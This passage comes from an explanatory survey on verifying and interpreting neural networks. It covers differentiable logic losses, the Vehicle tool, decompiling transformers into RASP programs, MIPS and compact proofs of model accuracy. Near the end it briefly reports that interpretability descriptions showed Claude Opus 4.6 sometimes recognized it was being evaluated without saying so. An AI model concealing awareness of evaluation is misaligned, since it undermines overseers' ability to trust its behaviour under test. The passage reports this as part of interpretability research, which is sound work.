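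*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to games with several players. A standard method for such games trains a new neural policy in each round to do well against the existing policies. Hennes and colleagues instead had a language model write each new policy as code, and their system performed about as well as the methods they compared it with.

Language models are less suited to picking numbers. They will usually guess badly at the constants that a controller like the one for TORCS needs, such as 3.97 and 48.79. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) has the language model write the structure of the program while a numerical search tunes the constants.

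### Turning a formula into a loss

Engineers can try to train a network to satisfy a specification. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A differentiable logic translates a specification into a loss that is zero when the specification holds and positive when it does not.

The speed controller must output at most 5 whenever d is under 20. In other words, d is at least 20 *or* the output is at most 5. The translation handles each part in turn:

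- "d is at least 20" becomes max(20 − d, 0), the amount by which d falls short.
- "The output is at most 5" becomes max(output − 5, 0), the amount by which the output is too high.
- "Or" becomes multiplication, since a product is zero if either factor is zero.

The loss is max(20 − d, 0) × max(output − 5, 0). If d is 15 and the output is 8, the loss is 5 × 3 = 15. If the output falls to 5, the loss is 0. In the first case, each unit of speed above 5 adds 5 to the loss, so training changes the weights to slow the car down. The company would add this loss to the usual one for imitating careful drivers.

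The details of the translation matter. With this one, an output of 8 when d is 19.9 gives a loss of only 0.3, though the car exceeds the limit by as much as before. Having "or" take the smaller of the two amounts instead of their product creates another problem. If d is 19 and the output is 8, the smaller amount is 1, which comes from the distance. The network can't change the distance, and a slightly lower speed would leave the loss at 1, so training would get no guidance.

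Komendantskaya (2025) explains in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that researchers are still looking for a fully satisfactory translation. The phrases "for every" and "there exists" are the hardest to translate. Among several well-known logics with degrees of truth, only one has sound and complete rules for these phrases, but its operations are not continuous, so it is unsuitable for gradual training. A recent proposal treats "for every" as a kind of average.

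However the formula is translated into a loss, a loss of zero on the training points doesn't prove that the network obeys the formula at other points. Suppose the requested speed is 30 and the training distances are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 25. A network that outputs 5 up to a distance of 15, and then adds one unit of speed for each further unit of distance, has a loss of zero at all five. But at a distance of 19 it outputs 9, which violates the formula.

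This kind of mistake is likely because a typical network's output changes continuously, so it can't jump from 5 to 30 at a distance of 20 as the two-line program does. The training points don't determine exactly where the output rises. A network that meets the specification must still output 5 or less at a distance of 20, so just beyond that distance its output will be lower than the program's.

Trainers can search for inputs that violate the specification and train on those too, but even a long search may miss some, so they also need a verifier that covers the whole region. The verifier must check the same property that they used in training. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the training and verification versions have differed even for simple properties. Part of the problem is that VNN-LIB, the usual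 format for verifiers, is so basic that one line of mathematics can become a couple of thousand lines.

### From specification to proof with Vehicle

Vehicle is a language and compiler that let people write a property once and use it for training, verification and proof. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it with a simulated car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 meters wide. At each step the wind may change by up to 1. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of up to 0.25 meters. A network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a correction c to the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, that is, that it stays within 3 meters of the center.

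If the car kept moving as before, the next reading would be about x + (x − y), or 2x − y. The network's output, c, has to cancel most of this. The specification requires c + 2x − y to be between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

This is just enough to keep the car on the road. Sensor errors can make the car's next position differ from c + 2x − y by at most 0.75 (twice the error in x plus the error in y), and the wind can add at most 1. Since 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, the car will be within 3 meters of the center at the next step. Both readings will then be within 3.25 again, so the same argument applies to every later step.

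In the specification, the user writes the requirement in meters. But the network works best with inputs between 0 and 1, so the program converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8, and 3.25 meters becomes about 0.906. Proofs about these converted numbers are difficult to connect to proofs about the real world, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the "embedding gap". If an engineer made a mistake when converting by hand, the verifier could prove a true statement about the wrong stretch of road. In Vehicle, the user includes the conversion formula in the specification, and the compiler uses it to work out the property that the network itself must satisfy.

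**Train.** Vehicle turns the specification into a loss and uses it to train the network in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

**Verify.** Vehicle turns the same specification into questions for Marabou, a neural network verifier, about every pair of readings in the range.

Vehicle translates the specification into the language of a proof assistant, where the user proves that any controller meeting the specification keeps the car on the road. The first version supported only Agda. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues added support for Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car's safety in all four.

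The proof assistant treats the network as an unknown function and the property that Marabou proved as an assumption. A kernel can therefore check that the car's safety follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption is true. The original tool, described in *Vehicle* (2022), stores a digital fingerprint of the network file so that it can detect changes made to the file after Marabou checked it. Users still have to trust Marabou and the Vehicle compiler, and the parts of Vehicle that handle training and verification come to over 60,000 lines of code. This gives much weaker assurance than having to trust only a small kernel.

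In return, users get a guarantee with no time limit, whereas tools that automatically analyze a network together with its surroundings can usually prove safety only for a fixed period. Daggitt and colleagues also applied their method to a simulated medical device that uses a network to choose doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes five inputs, such as the patient's weight and current drug concentration, and the drug concentration changes continuously between doses. Their Rocq proof that the system remains safe indefinitely is about 1,200 lines long. As with the car, the theorem is about a mathematical model, so its value depends on how accurately the model describes the patient.

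### Proof-carrying code with a neural part

George Necula introduced the term "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s for programs that come with a proof. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. According to Komendantskaya, the term now also covers languages such as Agda and Rocq, in which people can write both programs and proofs about them.

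Komendantskaya's extension, "proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code", is for programs that contain a neural network and requires three proofs. In the table, f is the trained network, e converts real-world measurements into the network's inputs, u converts the network's outputs back, and s is the rest of the system.

| Statement to prove | Meaning for the car in the crosswind |
|---|---|
| Ξ(f) | The network meets its specification for inputs between 0 and 1 |
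| For every g, if Ξ(g) then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) | Any network that does so also meets the specification in meters |
| For every h, if Φ(h) then Ψ(s(h)) | Any controller that meets the specification in meters keeps the car on the road |

The proof about the network is the hardest one to attach to a program. It comes from a verifier, and an attacker could exploit the verifier's bugs and rounding errors. Proving a whole verifier correct is nearly impossible in practice, so researchers have modified the verifier Marabou to output evidence that a simpler program can check.

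Much of this evidence relies on the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. For example, x ≤ 5 and −x ≤ −6 add up to 0 ≤ −1. Finding the right weights for thousands of inequalities may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

The first checker for this evidence was an unverified C++ program that could make rounding errors. Other researchers then wrote one in Imandra, which has exact arithmetic, and proved it correct. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Daggitt and colleagues hope to connect this checker to Vehicle. Until then, Vehicle's proofs about whole systems will assume that the result about the network is correct.

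### How large can the tasks and networks be?

Most of the short programs for driving and games, like the program that labels mouse behavior, took inputs that were already meaningful, such as an engine speed or the position of a ball. Bastani and colleagues extracted the ball's position from the screen before passing it to their decision tree, and Verma and colleagues left image inputs for future work.

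Even with suitable inputs, a short program may not be the best one. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, reports that deeper programs can perform better but are harder to understand, and limits their depth to four. The programming language can also limit performance. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that if the best strategy needs loops and the language has none, its method may produce a readable program that performs worse.

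Some of the lost accuracy comes from the search for a program rather than from the limits of programs themselves. Friedman and colleagues note that for many of their tasks, a person could write a perfect Transformer Program that training fails to find. This is a reason to expect better results from language models, which can draw on algorithms people already know, although they won't help where no short program exists.

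Size is the most obvious limit for networks. Daggitt and colleagues wrote that the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, whereas specialized verifiers could prove properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. The network that steers the car in the crosswind has two inputs and three layers.

But a larger network is not much use to a verifier without a good specification. In a well-known test case, a network advises pilots on avoiding collisions, based on five measurements such as the distance and angle to another aircraft. Engineers could specify, for example, that it must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. No such formula exists for networks that recognize images, so their specifications usually cover small regions around training images, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain. The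 proof gives no guarantee about a new photograph outside those regions.

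## Can a readable program be recovered from a network that is already trained?

Companies train most networks for accuracy alone, and retraining them in a readable form would be expensive and might make them worse. Decompilation is the attempt to recover a readable program from a network's weights without changing the network. It is named after software tools that turn machine code back into source code. The program must be short enough to read and still do what the network does. Researchers have found such programs for small networks that each learned a single, well-defined task.

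### RASP and Tracr

Python is an awkward language for describing a transformer. A Python program usually works through a list one item at a time, while a transformer processes all positions together and does so for a fixed number of layers. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, a language that works the same way. Its variables are sequences with one value per position, and its main operations correspond to parts of a transformer:

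- An elementwise operation acts on each position separately. For example, adding [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] gives [5, 7, 9]. Feed-forward layers do this in a transformer.
- "Select" compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as having the same letter. The marks correspond to a pattern of attention.
- "Aggregate" uses the marks to move information. Each position receives the average of the values it selected, so a position that selects all of [10, 20, 30] receives 20.

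To reverse "hey" in RASP, each position selects the position equally far from the other end and copies its letter. To count how often each letter occurs in "hello", each position selects every position with the same letter, and another operation counts the selections, which gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. RASP has no loop that runs longer for some inputs than for others, because a transformer applies the same number of layers to every input.

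Weiss and colleagues also trained a transformer on a harder counting task. It got 99.9% of test answers right, and its attention looked like the selections in their RASP program. But they had trained it to imitate those selections, so this result doesn't show what a transformer learns without that guidance.

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, turning each select-aggregate pair into an attention head and each elementwise operation into a feed-forward layer. Researchers know exactly which algorithm the resulting network runs, so they can use it to test interpretability tools. Recovering a program from a trained network is harder because training does not require variables to be kept apart, while a compiler can give each one its own place in the network.

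### Rewriting a transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover programs from transformers they trained in the standard way. Their method applies to networks built like the 2019 language model GPT-2. It rewrites the whole network as a program, then removes everything that isn't needed. The programs are in D-RASP ("decompiled RASP"), a dialect of RASP in which a position can select others to different degrees, as in real attention.

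A D-RASP program starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself. The network converts each variable into a list of numbers and adds the two lists together. The strength of attention between two positions is a product of their summed lists, with learned matrices in between, so it can be separated into four parts: (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. One attention head therefore becomes four selects, which compare symbols with symbols, symbols with positions, positions with symbols, and positions with positions.

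For each select, Huang and colleagues multiply the learned matrices into a single table. If the table compares symbols with symbols, each row and column stands for a symbol, and each entry shows how strongly one symbol draws information from another. A person can read such a table, unlike the individual numbers inside the network, which usually have no meaning on their own.

Layer normalization gets in the way of this algebra. At several points, the network rescales its numbers by dividing them by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. This depends on all the numbers at once, so the parts no longer separate. The method therefore assumes that a constant can replace the division without changing what the network does:

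(x − mean) / spread × γ + β becomes (x − mean) × γ′ + β

Here γ and β are numbers the network learned, and γ′ is the new constant. Assuming the replacement makes no difference, the D-RASP program gives the same output as the network on every input. Huang and colleagues prove this layer by layer, by showing that the numbers in each layer are always a weighted sum of the program's variables. Other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work with constants here and found little loss in performance, so the assumption is less drastic than it may seem.

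### From sixteen million lines to three

The exact program is usually far too long to read. It has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four attention heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers.

The number of variables grows tenfold with every layer. Each head can move any variable to new positions, so four heads add four moved copies to each original, making five variables. Huang and colleagues also split each feed-forward layer into one piece per variable, which doubles the total. The two variables at the start become 20, then 200, then 2,000. In the fourth layer, each of the four heads compares every variable with every other, which takes 2,000 × 2,000 × 4 = 16 million selects.

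To find out which lines matter, the researchers replace a line's input with a constant and check whether the output changes. They test many lines at once by putting an adjustable gate on each connection and training the gates so that as many as possible shut while the output stays close to the network's. They begin with large groups of lines and write out individual lines only for the groups that remain.

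The next step is to replace learned parts with named ones from a library. If a learned table has large entries only where row and column are the same symbol, the program can use "k == q", which selects the same symbol. Another named table selects the position just before the current one. For feed-forward layers, one named operation puts a 1 at the largest entry in a list and a 0 everywhere else. If nothing in the library fits, the method looks for a simpler table that is mostly zeros and whole numbers, or a person examines what the operation does to sample inputs.

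For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to the same three lines. The first line averages the symbols over the whole string, which gives each symbol's share. The second uses the shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction.

### Programs for copying, brackets and sorting

In the copying task, no symbol appears twice. The network reads a start marker, the numbers 14, 23, 6 and 9, and a separator, and must then write 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. In simplified notation, the recovered program is:

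```
previous = the symbol one position to the left
next     = the symbol at the place where previous
           equals the current symbol
answer   = next, or the end marker if nothing is found
```

The first line of the program records beside each number the symbol that came before it, so it records 14 beside 23 and 23 beside 6. At the separator, a special rule retrieves the first number. After the network writes 14, the second line looks for an earlier place where the previous symbol was 14, finds 23 there, and copies it. The same step then produces 6 after 23 and 9 after 6. No number follows 9, so a constant preference for the end marker makes the program output that marker.

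A reader can predict from this program where it would go wrong. Given the input 14, 23, 14, 6, the program would find both 23 and 6 after a 14 and couldn't determine which should come next.

Another network learned to read brackets nested up to four deep and list which symbols could come next. Aggregating gives averages, so its program can use only the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the text so far. The start marker appears exactly once, so its share equals that of a single symbol. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker. After four opening brackets, the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. Since 4/5 is not less than four times 1/5, the program does not allow a fifth opening bracket. It allows a closing bracket when there are more opening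 than closing brackets so far, and allows the text to end when the numbers are equal.

The sorting program writes a list in order by repeatedly looking for the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote. When there is none, its attention spreads over many numbers, which is its signal to stop. This program is much easier to follow than the 300 lines of sorting rules that Friedman and colleagues got from a network with a restricted design, but the tasks differ because their network had to produce the whole sorted list at once.

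### Which networks could researchers decompile?

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150, looking for length generalization, the ability to keep working on inputs longer than any seen in training. They counted a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program gave the same answer as the network at every position that counts. For each task, they used the network that generalized best.

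| Type of task | Tasks where the network generalized | Decompiled | Tasks where it did not | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as copying and sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This agrees with the conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) that a transformer will generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP program can do the task. The idea is plausible because the three-line copying program works equally well for 10 symbols or 100, whereas a network that learned a separate rule for each position would have none for positions beyond its training inputs. Earlier work had shown that generalization tends to occur on tasks that have such programs. The decompiled networks are more direct evidence because the programs were recovered from their weights.

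Whether a network generalizes doesn't always match whether it can be decompiled. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of eight tasks, changing only the random starting point. In one task, which combines three majority votes, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalized. In a harder version of copying, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled.

A failed decompilation also doesn't prove that a network has no short program. The method decompiled the networks for brackets nested two, four and twelve levels deep, but not the network for three levels, even though that network made no mistakes at any length. Decompilation failed because replacing the network's layer normalization with a constant changed its answers. The four other failures among networks that generalized had the same cause. The three-level network may well use much the same algorithm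 as the others, in a form the method can't handle.

Decompilation may also have failed on networks that don't generalize because the program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including long ones where the network's answers were wrong and perhaps erratic. To test this, the researchers took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs only. Three of them decompiled and three still did not, so a network can do a task almost perfectly without containing a short program that this method can find. This limits the use of decompilation for safety, because the networks most likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs are also the hardest to decompile.

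### What a 90% match leaves open

The first step, rewriting the network as a long program, comes with a proof under its assumption, but the later steps do not. In those steps, the researchers remove lines, substitute named tables and then check that the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of random inputs, a threshold they chose by common sense. The final program may therefore differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

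A proof about the recovered program doesn't carry over to the network, because the network may violate the property on inputs where the two disagree. Proving that an explanation matches a network on every input is a harder problem.

Researchers also need to know that their method wouldn't find a neat explanation for just any network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict emotions, because they hadn't corrected for the large number of comparisons. According to Méloux and colleagues, several popular interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Decompilation's failures are reassuring here because they show that it doesn't produce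 a short matching program for every network.

It is also reassuring that ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol all yielded the same program, even though they had seven different circuits after pruning. A circuit includes details such as which head does a job, and it usually applies to only one length of input. A circuit for copying would need a connection from the answer to every place where the next symbol might be, while the program needs only one line.

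### Turning small recurrent networks into Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) decompiled a different type of network. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. It therefore fits a Python loop much better than a transformer does. Their method, MIPS, is fully automatic:

1. Search for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on test data.
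2. Simplify its weights. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behavior, so MIPS converts them to a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Collect the hidden states from many inputs and look for a small set of distinct values that could stand for bits or whole numbers. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS reads them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.
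4. List how these values change at each step, and search for the simplest formulas that produce the same changes.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, the digit to write and the carry. The resulting program uses the addition method taught in school, applied to binary numbers. The digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of the three are.

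The second step, simplification, makes the programs much easier to read. For example, one network adds the last five numbers it has read. Without simplification, its program starts with variables set to 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates them with rules such as "next a = −b + c + 190". With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The 62 did not include tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS often failed when a network's hidden state was noisy, or when the network used a continuous quantity instead of a fixed set of values.

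Whether a task has a readable solution depends partly on the type of network. MIPS failed to extract a program for finding the most common of a few numbers. That task takes three lines in D-RASP because a transformer can average over the whole input at once. MIPS did recover a program that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which a loop can do with one bit that flips at every 1. Huang and colleagues' best transformer for this task got only 63% of the longest inputs right, and they could not decompile it.

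Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the recovered program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof took manual work and covers only the program, not the network. That would be enough for someone who deploys the program and discards the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend. Tegmark also worked on MIPS.

### Learning to decompile from examples

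Researchers can use Tracr to generate any number of networks, each paired with the program that produced it. In principle, they could use these pairs to train a second network to read weights and output programs. Huang and colleagues mention several attempts to recover RASP programs from Tracr's networks, including a 2023 master's thesis called *Inverse Tracr*. But compiled weights look different from trained ones, so a method that works on Tracr's networks may not work on trained ones.

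In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used networks that keep the computation of a known program, but whose weights have become more like those of ordinary networks through further training. They trained a tool on 25 cases to score how likely each connection was to belong to the circuit, then tested it on 16 others. In the median case, a connection inside the true circuit outscored one outside it about 95% of the time. A method fitted separately to each network did just as well.

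This tool finds a circuit, but someone would still have to work out what algorithm it carries out. The tool is also hard to extend to ordinary transformers. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for them, so there are no reliable circuits to train the tool on.

### Do large language models contain programs?

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. Weiss and colleagues had already written that they didn't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language.

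A language model might still contain short programs for particular jobs. The best evidence is the induction head, a mechanism researchers have found in real language models. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it, as the copying program does. Huang and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a language model, and leave the search for other such programs to future work.

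Two other studies offer weaker hints. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The similarity was 0.48 on average, and higher when the next symbol was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, so GPT-2 may handle some symbols with fairly simple grammatical mechanisms. In *Meaning in Language Models*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer on computer programs and found that a linear formula could extract a simplified version of a program's meaning from the transformer's hidden states. This information appeared at almost the same time as the ability to write correct code. Both studies examine what information a network contains and how similar its states are, but neither recovers the steps of an algorithm.

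Even very small networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks with between 8 and 1,408 learned parameters, which researchers at the Alignment Research Center trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put a lot of effort into one with 432 but did not fully understand it. Yet Huang and colleagues reduced a transformer with about three million parameters to a three-line program. The difficulty evidently depends on more than size. The standard of success also matters, since a program can match 90% of a network's answers without accounting for everything the network does.

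Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about large models. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data. He presents his wider view as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step toward recovering a program.

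Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct practical value. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact, but a complete account proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

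Lindsey also argues that this work is urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is proving easier than fully explaining its mechanisms.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such translator in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They make two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. They train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized it was being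 evaluated without mentioning it. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

Reconstruction tests whether a description gives the second copy information about the internal numbers, a test that ordinary explanations in words lack. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or clear, so the two copies could come to use words in a way that misleads a human reader. A description also can't be run on a new input, as a program can, to predict what the model will do.

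## Can it be proved that an explanation matches the network?

So far, researchers have proved that an explanation matches the network only for very small networks and for small parts of larger ones. Huang et al. and Palumbo et al. checked their explanations only on samples of inputs, but a proof must also cover untested inputs. Proving even simple properties of a network is hard because the usual methods lose precision with every layer.

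### How a verifier bounds a network

Many verifiers start from the range of possible inputs and work out a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose the input x is between 0 and 10, and two neurons compute

a = max(x, 0) and b = max(10 − x, 0).

Suppose two neurons, a and b, can each be anywhere from 0 to 10, and b falls by exactly as much as a rises. If the network then adds them, the sum s = a + b is always 10. The simplest kind of verifier establishes only that s is between 0 and 20, because it stores a range for each neuron but not how the neurons vary together.

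More layers widen the range further. Suppose the next two neurons compute max(s − 5, 0) and max(15 − s, 0), and the network adds the results. Since s is always 10, both are 5 and the sum is 10 again. But if the verifier's range for s is 0 to 20, its range for each neuron is 0 to 15, and its range for the sum is 0 to 30. Another layer of the same kind gives 0 to 40, and another 0 to 50. If the specification is that the output must be at most 12, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the network always outputs 10.

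One remedy is to split the inputs into cases. When x is between 0 and 1, a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 9 and 10, so s is between 9 and 11. Ten such cases cover every x. But a network with 20 inputs, each split ten ways, would need 10^20 cases. In an interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, the verification researcher Jason Gross summed up earlier work on networks as "interval propagation and case analysis." Better verifiers track some relationships between neurons and would get this small example exactly right, but they also have to approximate on large networks.

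### Proving the accuracy of a whole network

An explanation of a network might supply the relationships that a verifier misses. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layer. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

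The researchers first reverse engineered one network by the usual methods and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The network gives larger numbers more attention and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47. The hardest inputs are ones like 50, 49, 49, 49, where the three 49s together get almost as much attention as the 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

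The theorems have the form "this network is right on at least a fraction b of all inputs." Each proof consists of a general argument and a record of a calculation on a particular network. The argument shows that the calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this design, never produces a number above the true accuracy. Gross told Filan that the argument was on paper and the calculation was in PyTorch, though both could be done in a proof assistant. No proof assistant's kernel has checked these proofs.

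Some bounds on the network's accuracy can be proved without explaining how it works. It is trivially true that the accuracy is at least 0%. Running the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs and counting the correct answers gives the exact accuracy, and takes about a minute and a half. But each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64, so a network that reads 20 numbers would have about 10^36 possible inputs.

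Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of them variations on a few ideas. The table shows averages over the 151 networks. "Free numbers" are the quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behavior completely, if the structure assumed in the proof is right.

| How the proof covers the inputs | Operations | Accuracy proved | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
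| Runs every input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Goes through combinations of three numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Goes through pairs of numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Goes through pairs, without an averaging trick | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Goes through pairs, with attention reduced to one main pattern | 2^22 (4 million) | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The first shortcut uses very little of the explanation. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads, so the input 12, 30, 50, 7 lies, in effect, between inputs that contain only one of 12 and 30. If the network outputs 50 for all the inputs made from 50, 7 and just one of those two numbers, such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7, then it must also output 50 for the original. The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, of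 which there are at most 64^3 = 262,144. The order of the numbers has almost no influence, so the researchers assumed the least favorable order each time. These assumptions lower the proven accuracy by about five percentage points and make the proof about four million times shorter.

To make the proof even shorter, the researchers had to avoid going through combinations of three numbers. They used the fact that attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is. They grouped all the numbers well below the largest and assumed that the worst member of the group was always present. They also worked out the worst case for different parts of the network separately and added the results.

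Adding separate worst cases repeats the mistake in the a + b example, where the smallest a and the smallest b are both 0 but no x produces both at once. Gross and colleagues reduced the problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before they looked for worst cases. This raised the accuracy they proved from 34.9% to 70.2% for the same networks, with about the same amount of calculation.

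### Why a shorter proof needs more understanding

A proof can cover millions of inputs in a few steps only by using facts that are true of many inputs at once. One such fact, that the last number hardly affects where the network attends, is also part of an explanation of how the network works. Running every input uses no such facts and leaves 2^30 free numbers, one score for each of 64 possible answers on each of 64^4 inputs. Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs generally left fewer free numbers, but the relationship is loose. For example, reducing attention to one pattern leaves fewer free numbers than the plain proof by pairs but took slightly more operations on networks of this size.

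The researchers couldn't find a way to bound the part of the network that does the copying that takes little computation, and they link this to not fully understanding how that part works. It has to pass 64 different numbers through lists of only 32 entries, so it can't give each number its own entry.

A wrong or sloppy explanation leads to a weak theorem. Several proofs assume that the network's attention follows a single pattern. Gross and colleagues found that the closer a network came to having one pattern, the higher the accuracy they could prove for it, even with proofs of the same length. Proofs are therefore a possible way to grade explanations, and Gross told Filan that the project had shifted toward this aim because proofs about networks are so hard to get. He gave the example of a language model that labels another model's neurons, where it is hard to tell how far to trust the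 labels. If the model had to produce a proof instead, people could judge the explanation by the proof's length and the accuracy it established, which would be hard to game.

These results all come from a toy problem. Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more networks that took different quantities of numbers as input, but all of them had one layer and no feed-forward part. They also acknowledge that the proofs led to no new kind of insight.

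### When noise ruins the bound

The network's attention can be written as a 64-by-64 table of how strongly each possible last number draws on each other number. The main pattern in this table is that larger numbers get more attention, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Describing it takes one number per row and one per column, or 128 numbers instead of 4,096.

The remainder after subtracting the main pattern looks random. Deleting it does not harm the network, and Gross thinks it may even help. That would be enough in ordinary interpretability research, because researchers routinely test an explanation by replacing the unexplained part with zeros or averages. But a proof has to allow for the values that would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this problem structureless noise.

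The table is the product of four matrices, and the shortest proofs must avoid multiplying them out, which can make their error bounds far too loose. Suppose the network adds up 32 terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1 at random. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.6 in size. Someone who knows only the size of the terms has to allow for 3.2, nearly 6 times as much, in case they all have the same sign. Multiplying four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, so the worst case can be about 180 times the typical one. When Gross and colleagues bounded the noise in each matrix separately, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the accuracy they could prove was too low to be useful.

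For this network, Gross and colleagues could simply multiply the matrices and look at the result. A deeper network has nonlinear steps between the matrices, such as replacing negative values with zero, and the researchers would have to consider every way those steps could respond. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer.

### Certifying a circuit near particular images

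One way to make the problem manageable is to prove a match for only a small set of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) ask whether a circuit behaves like the full network on every image that differs only slightly from a given one.

To run a circuit alone, researchers have to fix the rest of the network at constant values, often zero. They then want to prove that the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by no more than a chosen amount δ for any image in the region around the given one. Verifiers normally check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues build one by placing a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feeding the same image to both. An ordinary verifier can then certify the bound.

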